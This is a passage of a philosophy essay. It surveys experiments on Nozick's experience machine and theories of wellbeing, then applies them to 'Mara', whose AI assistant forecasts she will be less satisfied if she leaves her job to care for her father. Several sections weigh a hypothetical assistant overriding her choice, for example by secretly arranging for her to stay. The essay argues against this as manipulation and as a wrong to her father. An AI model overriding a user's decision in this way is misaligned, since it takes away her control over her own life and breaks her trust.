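Buscicchi reports the 13 per cent as the result of reversing Nozick's case but doesn't mention the prison. This omission exaggerates the effect, since someone with no irrational attachment to the machine could still prefer it to a prison cell. The group that knew nothing about its real life is a fairer comparison, and it was almost evenly divided. The groups were also so small that a result of 50 per cent could easily be off by 20 points.

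Weijers tried to write a version that favoured neither side. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine, moving in and out without noticing, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened inside. He must now choose between the machine and reality for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked 77 students which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and everyone else, and 55 per cent chose the machine. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

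But Boris is much happier in the machine, so someone could think reality is good for him and still advise him to plug in. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

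In *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that only 29 per cent of their participants would enter an experience machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports results from American adults recruited online. Weijers offered them a permanent place in a machine that would provide enhanced versions of their favourite people. Of 140 respondents, 42 per cent said that accepting would be best for themselves. In a scenario given to another 101, their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of contact for ever, and 68 per cent said they should accept.

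| Case | Question | Machine or pill | Reality, or no pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, students | Own choice | 16% | 84% |
| Already in a machine, real life in prison | Own choice | 87% | 13% |
| Already in a machine, real life unknown | Own choice | 46% | 54% |
| Already in a machine, real life quite different | Own choice | 59% | 41% |
| Already in a machine, real life rich in Monaco | Own choice | 50% | 50% |
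| Boris, much happier in the machine | Best for him | 55% | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | Best for him | 10% | 90% |
| Hindriks and Douven's machine | Own choice | 29% | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven's pill | Own choice | 53% | 47% |
| Machine for one, family outside | Best for oneself | 42% | 58% |
| Machine for one, family in other machines | Best for oneself | 68% | 32% |

### Attachment to the status quo

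De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that people may refuse the machine because of risk aversion and status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. That would undermine the argument about welfare, because refusing the machine is evidence for the value of reality only if people refuse because the machine's experiences aren't real.

The effect on the argument about wants is less straightforward. Someone who stays out of the machine because she dislikes change is still turning down what she expects to feel best, so the aim premise is false of her. But the reply is supposed to protect people's aims, and inertia is hardly an aim. If she refuses only because she is used to things as they are, an adviser could fairly ask her to think again.

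Status quo bias probably accounts for some of the refusals. In an earlier run of the Boris experiment, Weijers found that about 60 per cent of students chose the machine for a stranger who had spent half his life in one, compared with 48 per cent for a stranger who had not, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But the bias can't easily explain all the refusals. As Rowland notes, the machine is the status quo in De Brigard's reversed case, so the bias should keep people in it. Yet 54 per cent of those who knew nothing about their real lives would have left the machine, even though they remembered no other life.

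Basil Smith, another philosopher who ran experiments on the machine, argued in 2011 that the apparent bias may be a reasonable wish to hold on to people and places. This would help the reply a great deal if people want to keep the actual people they love, but much less if they only want to keep experiencing them. In both of Weijers's 2018 versions, the machine supplies the experience of family and friends, yet the share of respondents who would stay out falls from 58 to 32 per cent when the real family is gone. The real family therefore seems to have made the difference for about a quarter of respondents, although some may just have been avoiding the loneliness of a world without family or friends.

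Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, takes the other view. He imagines that everyone else has vanished, and expects that most of us would prefer simulated relationships to an empty real world if the two were equally pleasant. He offers no data on this case. If he is right, people care more about seeming to keep their relationships than about living in the real world. But someone who would accept a simulation of her father after he vanished may still refuse to leave her real father for one.

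### Distrust and failures of imagination

Some people refuse because they worry that the machine will malfunction or that the promised bliss won't arrive. Weijers found this imaginative resistance, in which readers reject part of the story, in 34 per cent of the students who refused Nozick's machine. Another 10 per cent seemed to add frightening details of their own, and 9 per cent objected that coming out every two years would be depressing.

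These refusals weaken both arguments. A student who expects the machine to fail, or expects to dread the breaks, expects to feel worse inside it. She is not giving up pleasure, so her answer does not show that she wants anything else or that anything else is good for her. Setting aside these three kinds of answer leaves roughly 30 of the 79 students, some of whom gave no useful explanation. That is far below 84 per cent, but still far too many for the aim premise to be true of everyone.

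Buscicchi thinks Weijers discarded too many responses. Weijers counted students who called the machine "scary or unnatural" as over-imaginative, but its artificiality is close to one of Nozick's reasons for refusing. Philosophers also have trouble with the story. Guido Löhr (2018) found failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople who did.

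The pill was meant to be less strange than a tank and electrodes, and more people accepted it, but it also requires them to give up less. Someone who takes it still sees the real world and lives among real friends, and gives up only having feelings that fit her circumstances. So the rise from 29 to 53 per cent does not measure how many people had refused the machine out of distrust. A general suspicion of pills is unlikely to explain why 47 per cent would not take this one, because 89 per cent of Hindriks and Douven's participants would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. Perhaps those who refused want their happiness to be about something.

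Some people gave moral reasons for refusing to plug in. One of Weijers's students wrote, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in Löhr's study said they could not ignore their husband and son. Buscicchi classes such answers as possible imaginative resistance, since Nozick says that nobody needs us to stay outside. He is right to set them aside in a test of hedonism, because hedonism is about what is good for the person choosing. But they are some of the most useful answers for assessing the aim premise, because these people name something they care about besides their own experience, the sort of thing Mara cares about in version A.

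The later questionnaires made the same exclusion in advance by telling people to ignore family, friends and dependants. That instruction makes sense if the researcher wants to know what is good for Boris, but it removes the motive the reply relies on most. The share of people who chose reality for Boris is therefore a poor estimate of how many would refuse the machine for themselves.

### Is the refusal itself pleasure-seeking?

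Matthew Silverstein (2000) defended hedonism by arguing that even the wish to stay out of the machine comes from the pursuit of pleasure. On his view, as Buscicchi summarises it, pleasure shapes how all our desires form. We learn to value truth, friendship and achievement because they usually make us happy, and we keep valuing them even in an unusual case where they wouldn't.

If this is right, the argument about welfare is much weaker. The hedonist can explain why we care about reality without supposing that reality is good in itself. Sharon Hewitt (2009) adds that we can't tell from our immediate reactions to the machine where they came from, and that thinking harder may not help. So we can't tell by introspection alone that we are responding to the value of reality.

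The argument about wants still holds, because how a desire began doesn't determine what it is a desire for. Mara may have come to love her father because he was good company when she was small. She now wants him to be looked after, and an assistant that offered her the pleasure without the care would have misunderstood her. Nozick makes a similar point about a man who takes pride in work that his friends secretly mock. The man enjoys his success because he thinks it is real, and the success is what he wants.

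To rescue the aim premise, Silverstein would have to claim that people refuse the machine because refusing itself feels better. Buscicchi replies that most people seem to turn down the more pleasant option knowingly, so anyone who insists that they are still pursuing pleasure must appeal to unproven unconscious desires. He accepts a weaker version of the claim, in which some people refuse because the thought of climbing into the tank distresses them now. Some people avoid present distress even when this makes things much worse later, as when they put off going to the dentist. Nozick tells readers to disregard these few bad moments, but they may not manage it. This would explain some refusals in a way that fits the aim premise, but how many is an open question.

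### Not everyone, and not at any price

*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists use these mixed results to argue that there is no widespread intuition in favour of reality, and that Nozick's argument therefore fails. A divided response is a problem for the argument about welfare, which relied on nearly everyone agreeing that life in the machine would lack something. The argument about wants is compatible with the division, because its claim is only that many people want more than experience. But the reply is then limited to those people. Sixteen per cent of the students would have plugged in even to Nozick's original machine, and the aim premise may be true of some of them.

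Rowland's 90 per cent, apparently the best result for reality, supports the reply less than it seems to, because his respondents gave up no pleasure on Boris's behalf. Buscicchi calls this the freebie problem. If there is any chance that reality is good in itself, people may as well choose it when they lose nothing by doing so. He also objects that respondents had no option to say the two lives were equally good. Rowland responds that only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. If people cared only about pleasure, we would expect indifference, so the result does suggest that reality counts for something. It does not show that anyone would give up anything for reality, as Mara is doing.

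Other results show that people will give up only a limited amount of pleasure to live in reality. De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison by 87 to 13, and were evenly divided when real life was pleasant. Rowland suggests that many people value reality but value pleasure more, so they prefer a very pleasant life in the machine to a miserable one outside. This would not have surprised Nozick, who in 1989 set aside the comparison with a life of torture and did not object to using the machine in limited doses. In Weijers's 2018 data, people who had felt more depressed in the past week were more inclined to plug in, but he had tested many possible predictors without correcting for multiple comparisons.

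None of these experiments gradually increased the pleasure offered until people accepted, so they cannot show how much happiness a typical person would give up to stay in reality. Mara stands to lose a point or two, which is much less than a lifetime of bliss.

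## What desire and objective-list theories imply for the reply

Responses to the experience machine count against the aim premise, but a defender of override can drop that premise and argue that leaving her job is bad for Mara, whatever her aim. The main theories of wellbeing differ on what makes a life go well for the person living it, so they differ on when a better forecast of someone's feelings shows that she has chosen badly for herself.

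### Hedonism and its paradox

For a hedonist, a better forecast of how someone will feel is always relevant to that person's own good. If the assistant is right that Mara will feel worse than she expects, going is worse for her than she thinks. Her reasons for going matter here only through their effect on how she feels.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure by its intensity and its duration. Duration can matter more than the gap between Mara's forecast of 6 for going and the assistant's forecast of 5. Suppose her father needs care for four years, and treat her ratings as a rough measure of pleasure. In version B, she expects a 6 each year if she goes, for a total of 24. If guilt would keep her at 5 for as long as she stayed, staying would bring 20. But if the guilt fades after a year, staying brings 5 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 26, so going is a mistake even on her own forecast.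 In version A, staying brings 7 a year, or 28. Going would bring 4 points less on her forecast and 8 less on the assistant's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a soul choosing between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Adding up pleasure as Bentham does has the awkward consequence that the oyster's life is better if it is long enough. John Stuart Mill avoided this by counting a pleasure's quality as well as its intensity and duration, so that no amount of animal pleasure could be worth as much as the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics have long objected that if nobility makes a pleasure better, pleasantness is no longer the only thing that counts, and Mill has given up hedonism. If Mill is right, a forecast needs to cover the kind of pleasure as well as the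 amount, which a score out of ten cannot do.

Hedonism remains attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. Its best defence against Nozick's machine, like Matthew Silverstein's, explains why people refuse to enter without supposing that reality is good in itself. It rests on what Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, that people often get the most pleasure by aiming at something else. Someone who keeps checking whether she is enjoying a novel can't lose herself in it. People who think that friendship or knowledge is valuable in itself will probably enjoy it more, so the belief is useful to them even if it is false. Our reluctance to enter the machine could come from such beliefs.

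The paradox gives a hedonist adviser some reason to leave Mara alone. She may cope better with years of caring if she thinks about what she owes her father than if she monitors her own mood, and an assistant that kept sending her satisfaction forecasts could make her more miserable. But the paradox concerns people who pursue their own pleasure, and an adviser can aim at Mara's pleasure while she thinks about something else, much as a parent can choose a game for a child who only wants to win. A good forecast would already include any comfort she takes in doing her duty. If the forecast is still 5, the paradox does little to protect her choice.

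Hedonism alone, however, does not justify overriding Mara. It is a theory of what is good for her, and going may be right even though it is bad for her, because her father's pleasure and pain matter too. A utilitarian would want a forecast for both of them, but the assistant has made one only for her.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes preference-hedonism, the view that the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers. He points out that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy don't feel alike, but we want all of them while we are having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. A preference-hedonist would say that thinking in torment was better for him. Mara might likewise prefer a hard day with her father to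 an easy day at the office. On this view, a forecast that she will be less happy doesn't settle which experience is better for her unless it also predicts which one she would prefer.

In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), the philosopher Chris Heathwood argues that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire, and that the most plausible form of hedonism is therefore also the most plausible desire theory.

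### Fulfilment and felt satisfaction

Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) that, on standard desire theories, a person's desire is fulfilled if what she wants happens, even if she never knows it. Parfit imagines a man who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they deceive him and he never finds out, a preference-hedonist has to say that this is not bad for him, because his experience is the same either way. A desire theorist can say that he is worse off, because he didn't get what he wanted.

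A forecast of feelings is therefore relevant to only some of what Mara wants. On a simple desire theory, each fulfilled desire adds to her wellbeing in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated desire subtracts from it. Suppose she wants to look after her father with a strength of 8, to keep her job with a strength of 5, and to have restful days with a strength of 2. Going would fulfil the first desire and frustrate the other two, for a total of 8 − 5 − 2 = 1, while staying would total −8 + 5 + 2 = −1. If caring turns out to be more exhausting than she expects, she will want rest more, and the 2 might become a 5. Going would then total −2 and staying 2. So a better forecast can change the result, but only through her desires about how her days go. The more strongly her other desires favour going, the larger the forecasting error must be to change the result.

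### Which desires count

Some fulfilled desires don't seem to benefit the person who has them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who apparently has a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears about it. If every fulfilled desire is good for the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life better, which he finds implausible. Philosophers call this the scope problem, because a desire theorist needs a way to tell which desires bear on a person's welfare.

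One option, which Parfit calls the Success Theory, is to count only desires about one's own life. He gives the example of an exile who can't communicate with his children. If the exile only wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of the children without his knowledge, his own life has not gone worse. But if he tried to be a good parent and his mistakes ruin his children's lives, he has failed at something he wanted to do, which is bad for him even if he never learns of it.

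Mark Overvold proposed a similar restriction, that a desire bears on a person's welfare only if what she wants could not be the case at a time when she didn't exist. Heathwood objects that this excludes a fan's desire for his team to win, even though the win can matter to him as much as anything about himself. He has proposed counting only what the person is aware of, but some philosophers object that a secret affair harms a spouse who never discovers it. Others accept that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit.

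For Mara, the result depends on exactly what she wants. If she wants to look after her father herself, that is a desire about her own life, so both Parfit's Success Theory and Overvold's theory count its fulfilment as good for her, however she feels. If she only wants him to have good care, whoever provides it, her desire could be fulfilled without her involvement, and neither theory counts that as good for her. In that case the assistant could help without overriding her by looking for a good care home.

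### Is self-sacrifice possible?

In version A, Mara seems to give up some of her own good for her father's sake. Overvold argued in 1980 that this would be impossible if a person's self-interest were whatever they most wanted, all things considered. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) sets out the argument. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed, and worse for the person than something else they could have done. But a voluntary act is the one the person most wants to do. If they are also well informed, a desire theory of this kind implies that the act is best for them, so it can't be a self-sacrifice.

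Overvold's example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only asset is a life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. Heathwood adds that the father would otherwise have had a long and satisfying life, despite spells of guilt he would eventually have overcome. He plainly gives up a good life for his sons. But if the best life for a person is whichever one he prefers when fully informed, the father gives up nothing. Richard Brandt, who had defended the desire theory, came to accept this objection.

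If the theory Overvold criticizes were true, no one could fairly object that Mara's choice is bad for her. She knows roughly what she will lose by going, and if she still prefers to go after hearing the assistant's forecast, going is best for her. But version A would then be a case of successful self-interest. A defender of override could restate the aim premise as the claim that people choose what they think is best for them, which this theory would make nearly true by definition.

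Heathwood thinks that a desire theorist can count every desire and still allow for self-sacrifice. In his view, we should compare possible lives by the desires the person would have during each one, considering how many would be fulfilled or frustrated and how strong they would be, rather than by which whole life the person now prefers. If the father had lived, he would have had many more fulfilled desires, enough to outweigh his disappointment about the college. He therefore makes a sacrifice, because he prefers the life that is worse for him.

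Someone can fully understand that a life would be worse for her and still prefer it. Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, everyone else is miserable, but she enjoys a life of decadence and no longer minds their misery. In the other, everyone else flourishes, but she toils, hates it, and no longer cares about the others. She can see that the first life would fulfil far more of her desires, yet she chooses the second because of what she cares about now.

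A sacrifice that lasts only one evening is harder to explain. In another of Heathwood's cases, Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. She stays all evening, so she presumably wants to be there more than at the disco, and it may look as if she is doing what is best for herself. Heathwood replies that we have to consider the desires she would have had at the disco, where she might have become absorbed in the dancing. If she would instead have spent the evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he doubts that she has sacrificed anything.

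The same question arises for Mara. Staying came to −1 in the earlier calculation because it frustrated a desire of strength 8. If she stayed and got used to it, that desire might weaken to 3, and staying would come to −3 + 5 + 2 = 4. Going would then be worse for her even though she prefers it, as the reply supposes. But this defence also makes forecasts more important, because an adviser who could predict Mara's future desires might know better than she does whether going is bad for her. She could agree that it is without admitting a mistake, since she isn't going for her own good.

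Version B is different because Mara expects that guilt would leave her worse off if she chose otherwise. Heathwood denies that someone in this position makes a sacrifice by giving to charity. If Mara's guilt would in fact soon fade, she does give something up, but only by accident.

In version A, the sense in which Mara wants to go may also matter. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to try to get it. If only genuine attraction counts, Mara doesn't benefit from going if she does so grudgingly, out of duty, but she may benefit if she embraces the task.

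Parfit thinks we shouldn't simply add up desires. Suppose someone gives you an addictive drug that brings no pleasure but makes you strongly want another dose every morning, and guarantees you a lifetime's supply. You would have thousands of strong, fulfilled desires, but hardly anyone would think your life had improved. Parfit finds it more plausible to count only global preferences, those about your life as a whole or a large part of it. Mara's preference about how to spend these years would then count, but not her wish every morning for more sleep.

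Parfit ignores the daily desires for the drug because the person has already considered them in forming her global preference. But Mara formed hers expecting a 6, so she hasn't yet considered what a 5 would be like. This is a good reason to tell her about the forecast. However, Heathwood points out that some people have no global preferences, and that other philosophers doubt that global preferences should always prevail over local ones.

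### What a better-informed Mara would want

People also want things because they don't know enough. Heathwood's example is a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become allergic to cherries. Many desire theorists therefore appeal to idealised desires, the ones a person would have if she knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. In version B, Mara would probably want to stay if she knew that her guilt would fade. But in version A, she would still have her reason for going after learning that her satisfaction will fall to 5, though vividly imagining those years might change her mind.

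Giving someone what she would want if she were better informed doesn't always benefit her. James Griffin observed that even if he would love caviar after educating his palate, giving him caviar now doesn't benefit him. Peter Railton's version of the desire theory avoids this problem by treating the informed person as an adviser. On this view, what is good for Griffin is what a fully informed Griffin would want for the actual Griffin, whose palate is uneducated, and that might well not be caviar.

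Heathwood notes that the adviser, a fully informed Griffin, might despise his ignorant self and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for Griffin, but then the theory is circular, because it explains what is good for Griffin by appeal to an adviser who wants it.

David Sobel (1994) doubted that one person could take in all the lives she would have to compare, since knowing one kind of life from the inside can make it impossible to know another as it really is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who has also lived as a cook and a gardener can't know what it is like to be a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and known nothing else. Connie Rosati (1995) questioned the adviser's authority. Someone who had absorbed that much information might have a very different personality, and it isn't clear why the actual person should accept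 the adviser's preferences as a guide.

Appealing to idealised desires can also reintroduce a reason to override Mara's choice. An assistant could say that Mara's good is whatever she would want if she were fully informed, and that it can judge this better than she can because it has more of the relevant information. It could then override her and claim to be carrying out her own deeper wishes.

The problem with this argument is that the assistant can have the information without knowing how Mara would respond to it. It may know that she will be at 5, but it also needs to know what she, with her values, would want once she understood this. Nobody can ask the fully informed Mara, so a confident claim about her is hard to check. An assistant that assumes anyone who understood the figures would choose the happier option is relying on the aim premise again. The theory doesn't allow this, because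 the informed person learns only non-evaluative facts, such as the forecast of 5, and not that a 5 is a good enough reason to stay.

The assistant can test its claim in part by telling Mara what it knows. If she still wants to go, that is some evidence that a fully informed Mara would want her to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even on an informed-desire theory, a person benefits from the fulfilment of a desire only if they actually have it. Even if a better-informed Mara would want to keep her job, keeping the actual Mara in it against her will does not fulfil any desire she has.

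Heathwood's own theory makes idealisation less necessary. Eating the pie fulfils one desire, but the allergic reaction frustrates many others, so the man is worse off overall by the standard of his actual desires. An adviser who accepts this theory has to predict what the man will want, which is difficult, but doesn't have to work out what an idealised version of him would want.

### Goods on a list

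On an objective-list theory, the importance of a forecast of feelings depends on how much weight feelings have on the list. Parfit suggests that the goods might include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. The legal philosopher John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. In 2011 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that his field should study positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

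Mara can use these lists to give a good answer to the charge that going is bad for her. Looking after her father could be an instance of moral goodness on Parfit's list, or of relationships and meaning on Seligman's, even if her satisfaction is 5 instead of 6. The forecast still has some weight on Seligman's list because positive emotion is one of his five goods, but Parfit's examples of good things don't include pleasure.

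The same lists could support a different kind of override. An assistant might keep Mara in her job because it develops her abilities, or push someone who doesn't want children towards having them because parenthood is on Parfit's list. It could do this without forecasting anyone's feelings, but it would have to choose a list, and the lists differ. Even with the right list, it would have to decide how much accomplishment is worth a given loss in a relationship, which none of these lists settles.

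Critics call objective lists élitist because a person may not care about some of the goods on them. One response is to require endorsement, so that a good benefits a person only if she values it. Parfit describes a view of this kind, on which what is good for someone is to have knowledge, mutual love or an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting just these things. He suggests that hedonism and the ordinary objective list might each contain only half of the truth. On the view he describes, an assistant can't benefit Mara by imposing accomplishments that she doesn't care about.

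Forecasts still matter when a person endorses a good. On Parfit's combined view, love without any pleasure has no value for the person, so a forecast that Mara would come to take no pleasure in being with her father would count heavily against going. A drop from 6 to 5 is much smaller than that. The wording of the endorsement requirement also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers require only that the person would value the good under certain conditions, such as being rational or informed. An assistant could then impose goods that Mara doesn't value because she would supposedly value them if she knew more.

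A list theorist can also object that overriding people's choices harms them. Parfit's examples of bad things include manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty, so an assistant that secretly arranged for Mara to stay would harm her in at least one of these ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions that a list can also include autonomy. It points out that no theory of wellbeing has direct moral implications, so someone can believe that a life without knowledge or beauty is impoverished and still think it wrong to interfere with the person living it.

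### The theories applied to Mara

| Theory | When a better forecast of feelings counts against her choice | Version A: she owes it to him | Version B: she fears lasting guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Always, as far as her own good goes | Going is worse for her on either forecast | Staying is better for her if the guilt fades |
| Desire theory: the life she prefers | Only if it changes her preference | Going is best for her | Going is best for her unless she changes her mind |
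| Desire theory: global preferences about her own life | If she hasn't yet taken it into account | Going is good for her if she wants to be the one who cares for him | Staying is better for her if she mainly wants a life without lasting guilt |
| Desire theory: all her desires added up | If it helps to predict frustrated desires | Going may be worse for her, though she prefers it | Staying is probably better for her |
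| Desire theory: informed desires | If knowing it would change what she wants | Going is best for her if she would still want it | Staying is probably best for her |
| Objective list | As far as pleasure is on the list | Going may be good for her even at 5 | Going may be good for her, though not for her own reason |
| Objective list with endorsement | Also if she would stop valuing or enjoying the good | Going is good for her if she values caring for him | Going does her little good if she wants only relief |

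In version B, most of these theories favour staying if the guilt would fade, so it matters much more whether the assistant is right about the guilt than whether going would bring a 6 or a 5. The ordinary objective list is an exception, because Mara could still gain a closer relationship with her father even if her reason for going is mistaken. On that theory, correcting her forecast would not settle what is best for her.

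In version A the theories disagree more. An adviser who says that going is bad for Mara because she will feel worse has to rely on hedonism, or on a view that gives feelings a great deal of weight. Parfit finds it striking that many philosophers have been convinced hedonists while many others have been equally convinced that hedonism is a gross mistake. An assistant can't settle that dispute by forecasting satisfaction more accurately.

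### Preference and happiness as measures of welfare

Economists have a practical version of this dispute over how to measure welfare. They came to judge it by the preferences that people's choices reveal because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people. Some prominent economists now want to aim at making people happier instead. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues against this change in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010). He accepts that information about happiness is sometimes useful, but thinks happiness should not replace preference as the measure, because the notion is too ambiguous and the objections to identifying welfare with happiness are too serious.

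Mara's rating is ambiguous in a similar way. In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler insists on distinguishing between using survey answers as evidence of how well people's preferences are being satisfied and using them as evidence of the quality of their experience. If Mara's score falls from 7 to 5, she might be having worse days, or she might be judging that her life contains less of what she wants. An assistant that treats the 5 as a measure of her welfare needs to determine which of these it has predicted.

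Hausman's defence of preference as a measure does not depend on the desire theory being true. He and the economist Michael McPherson have argued that preferences can be good, though fallible, evidence of welfare even if welfare doesn't consist in satisfying them. Mara's good could therefore consist in something other than getting what she prefers or feeling happy, and her choice and her predicted satisfaction can both be evidence about it.

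A person's preference is a good guide to her welfare when she is choosing for her own benefit and knows what she is doing. In version B, Mara is choosing for her own benefit, but she is probably wrong about how long the guilt will last. In version A, she may be well informed, but she isn't choosing for her own benefit, so her choice is weak evidence of what would be best for her. An assistant that goes along with her because it assumes people know what is good for them misunderstands her almost as badly as one that overrides her to make her happier. If it should respect her choice in version A, the reason has more to do with what she owes her father than with her welfare.

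## Commitments and obligations to others

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the assumption that people always serve their own interests. He distinguished sympathy, in which another person's suffering makes us feel worse, from commitment, in which we act because we think something is wrong, however we feel. For example, you feel sympathy if knowing that a regime tortures its prisoners makes you sick, but you show commitment if you feel no worse off and are still ready to do something to stop the torture because you think it is wrong.

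Sen thought that acting on sympathy is egoistic in an important sense. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, gives the conditions for this: the action benefits both someone else and the helper, and the helper would not have done it without the prospect of her own benefit. Merely feeling sympathy doesn't meet the last condition, because Mara can feel sympathy for her father and still go for another reason.

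Suppose a man visits a lonely neighbour because her loneliness depresses him. Peacock writes a helper's expected gain as pW, where p is the probability that the help works and W is how much better the helper will feel if it does. If the man overestimates W, the visit may not be worthwhile for him, and a more accurate forecast would help him decide whether to go. If he instead visits because he thinks neighbours should look after each other, learning that he overestimated W gives him no reason to stay at home. But p still matters to him, because a visit that doesn't help her fails by his own standard. A committed person may therefore also need good forecasts, though mainly of how the other person will fare.

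Version B differs slightly from sympathy because Mara's guilt depends more on what she does than on how her father fares. If a care home looked after him as well as Mara could, she might still feel guilty, whereas a daughter moved only by sympathy would be content. But like that daughter, Mara would not go unless she expected to feel better, so her reason for going depends on how she predicts she will feel.

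In version A, Mara's reason contains no such prediction. A commitment is a reason to act that a person treats as binding even when acting on it lowers her own expected wellbeing, and Mara had already accepted a fall to 6. Sen first defined commitment as requiring such a loss, then dropped the requirement because people sometimes enjoy doing their duty. Under the wider definition, a person acts from commitment if she would have made the same choice even if she had expected another option to be better for her. Peacock concludes that a committed choice can have any expected effect on the chooser's welfare. Mara would be just as committed if the assistant had forecast that caring would raise her to 8.

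Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has got it. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, he would have had nothing to complain about, because his friend's pleasure in the large one would have pleased him. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment. So a person may choose a sacrifice without being content with it, and an adviser can't infer from her choice what makes her feel best.

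Sen generalized the point in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, published in 1985. He argued that we have to see a person in terms of both wellbeing and agency, and that neither can be reduced to the other. A person's agency concerns how far she can pursue the goals she has reason to value, including goals that don't benefit her. *Sen on well-being* (2011) quotes a passage in which he accepts that a person may sacrifice her wellbeing for other goals, and so not make full use of her freedom to achieve wellbeing. If Mara's employer released her from a contract that tied her to her job, she would gain agency but lose wellbeing by going to her father, and an assistant that tracked only her satisfaction would count the release as a setback.

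### What a promise does

Suppose soon after her father's diagnosis, Mara promised to look after him herself. Her promise gave him a right he didn't have before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote in 1955 that someone who receives a promise has "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the other person's will in that matter. Her father can therefore release her from the promise, but her employer can't, and neither can an assistant, however good its forecasts are.

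It is puzzling that a few words can create an obligation, and David Hume compared promising to transubstantiation. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who developed Hart's idea, thinks we have the power to bind ourselves because it gives us more control over our lives, for instance by letting us cooperate with people who need to rely on us. David Owens thinks we often value having authority over other people's actions for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require it of you, and I may value that right apart from any assurance that you will turn up. Seana Shiffrin thinks people need the power to promise in order to have close relationships on equal terms. None of these accounts implies that a promise lapses when keeping it turns out to be less pleasant than expected.

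Raz also explained why people don't simply weigh a promise against their comfort. On his view, a promise is both a reason to do the thing and a reason to disregard some of the considerations against it. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and wakes to perfect beach weather, shouldn't compare the pleasure of the beach with the value of her word, because the promise was meant to rule out that comparison. But if her child falls seriously ill, she can stay with the child. Mara's promise presumably requires her to disregard tiredness and dull evenings, but perhaps not a breakdown. Whether it requires her to disregard a fall from 6 to 5 depends on what she undertook to do, and she can't determine that from the forecast alone.

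Mara may have promised nothing, but McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, give commitments to parents as an example of responsibilities that people don't acquire voluntarily. Philosophers disagree about where such duties come from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* discusses theories that appeal to debt, friendship, gratitude and special goods. Other philosophers appeal to a person's identity as a son or daughter. Jeske (2016), in *Filial duties*, argues that our most significant obligations to our parents come from our intimate relationships with them, if we have them. On Jeske's view, Mara might owe little to a father who had been cold and distant. She can therefore be wrong about what she owes, but her mistake would be about her relationship with him, and predicting her satisfaction wouldn't reveal it.

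The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* describes such duties as agent-relative reasons, which one person can have even if others who could help do not. If Mary would enjoy a dinner, anyone able to buy it for her has some reason to do so, but her friend Peter has a further reason that a stranger lacks. Likewise, a professional carer might look after Mara's father more skilfully than she would, but wouldn't acquire Mara's reason for doing it. Most people also think it wrong to break a promise merely to do slightly more good. On that view, a small gain in the promiser's own satisfaction would hardly justify breaking it either.

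Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, deny that these duties are basic, but they can still explain why we should usually honour them. People rely on their families and friends, and John Stuart Mill thought that few things hurt more than when someone we depend on fails us in an hour of need. But on this view the duty no longer holds when breaking it would do more good overall. A consequentialist assistant could in principle justify keeping Mara in her job, though it would have to count what her father loses as well as what she gains.

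### Wronging her father

If Mara owes her father her care, an adviser that overrides her decision may wrong him as well as her. Her promise gave him the authority to hold her to it or release her from it. An assistant that secretly arranged for her to stay in her job would be exercising that authority without asking him.

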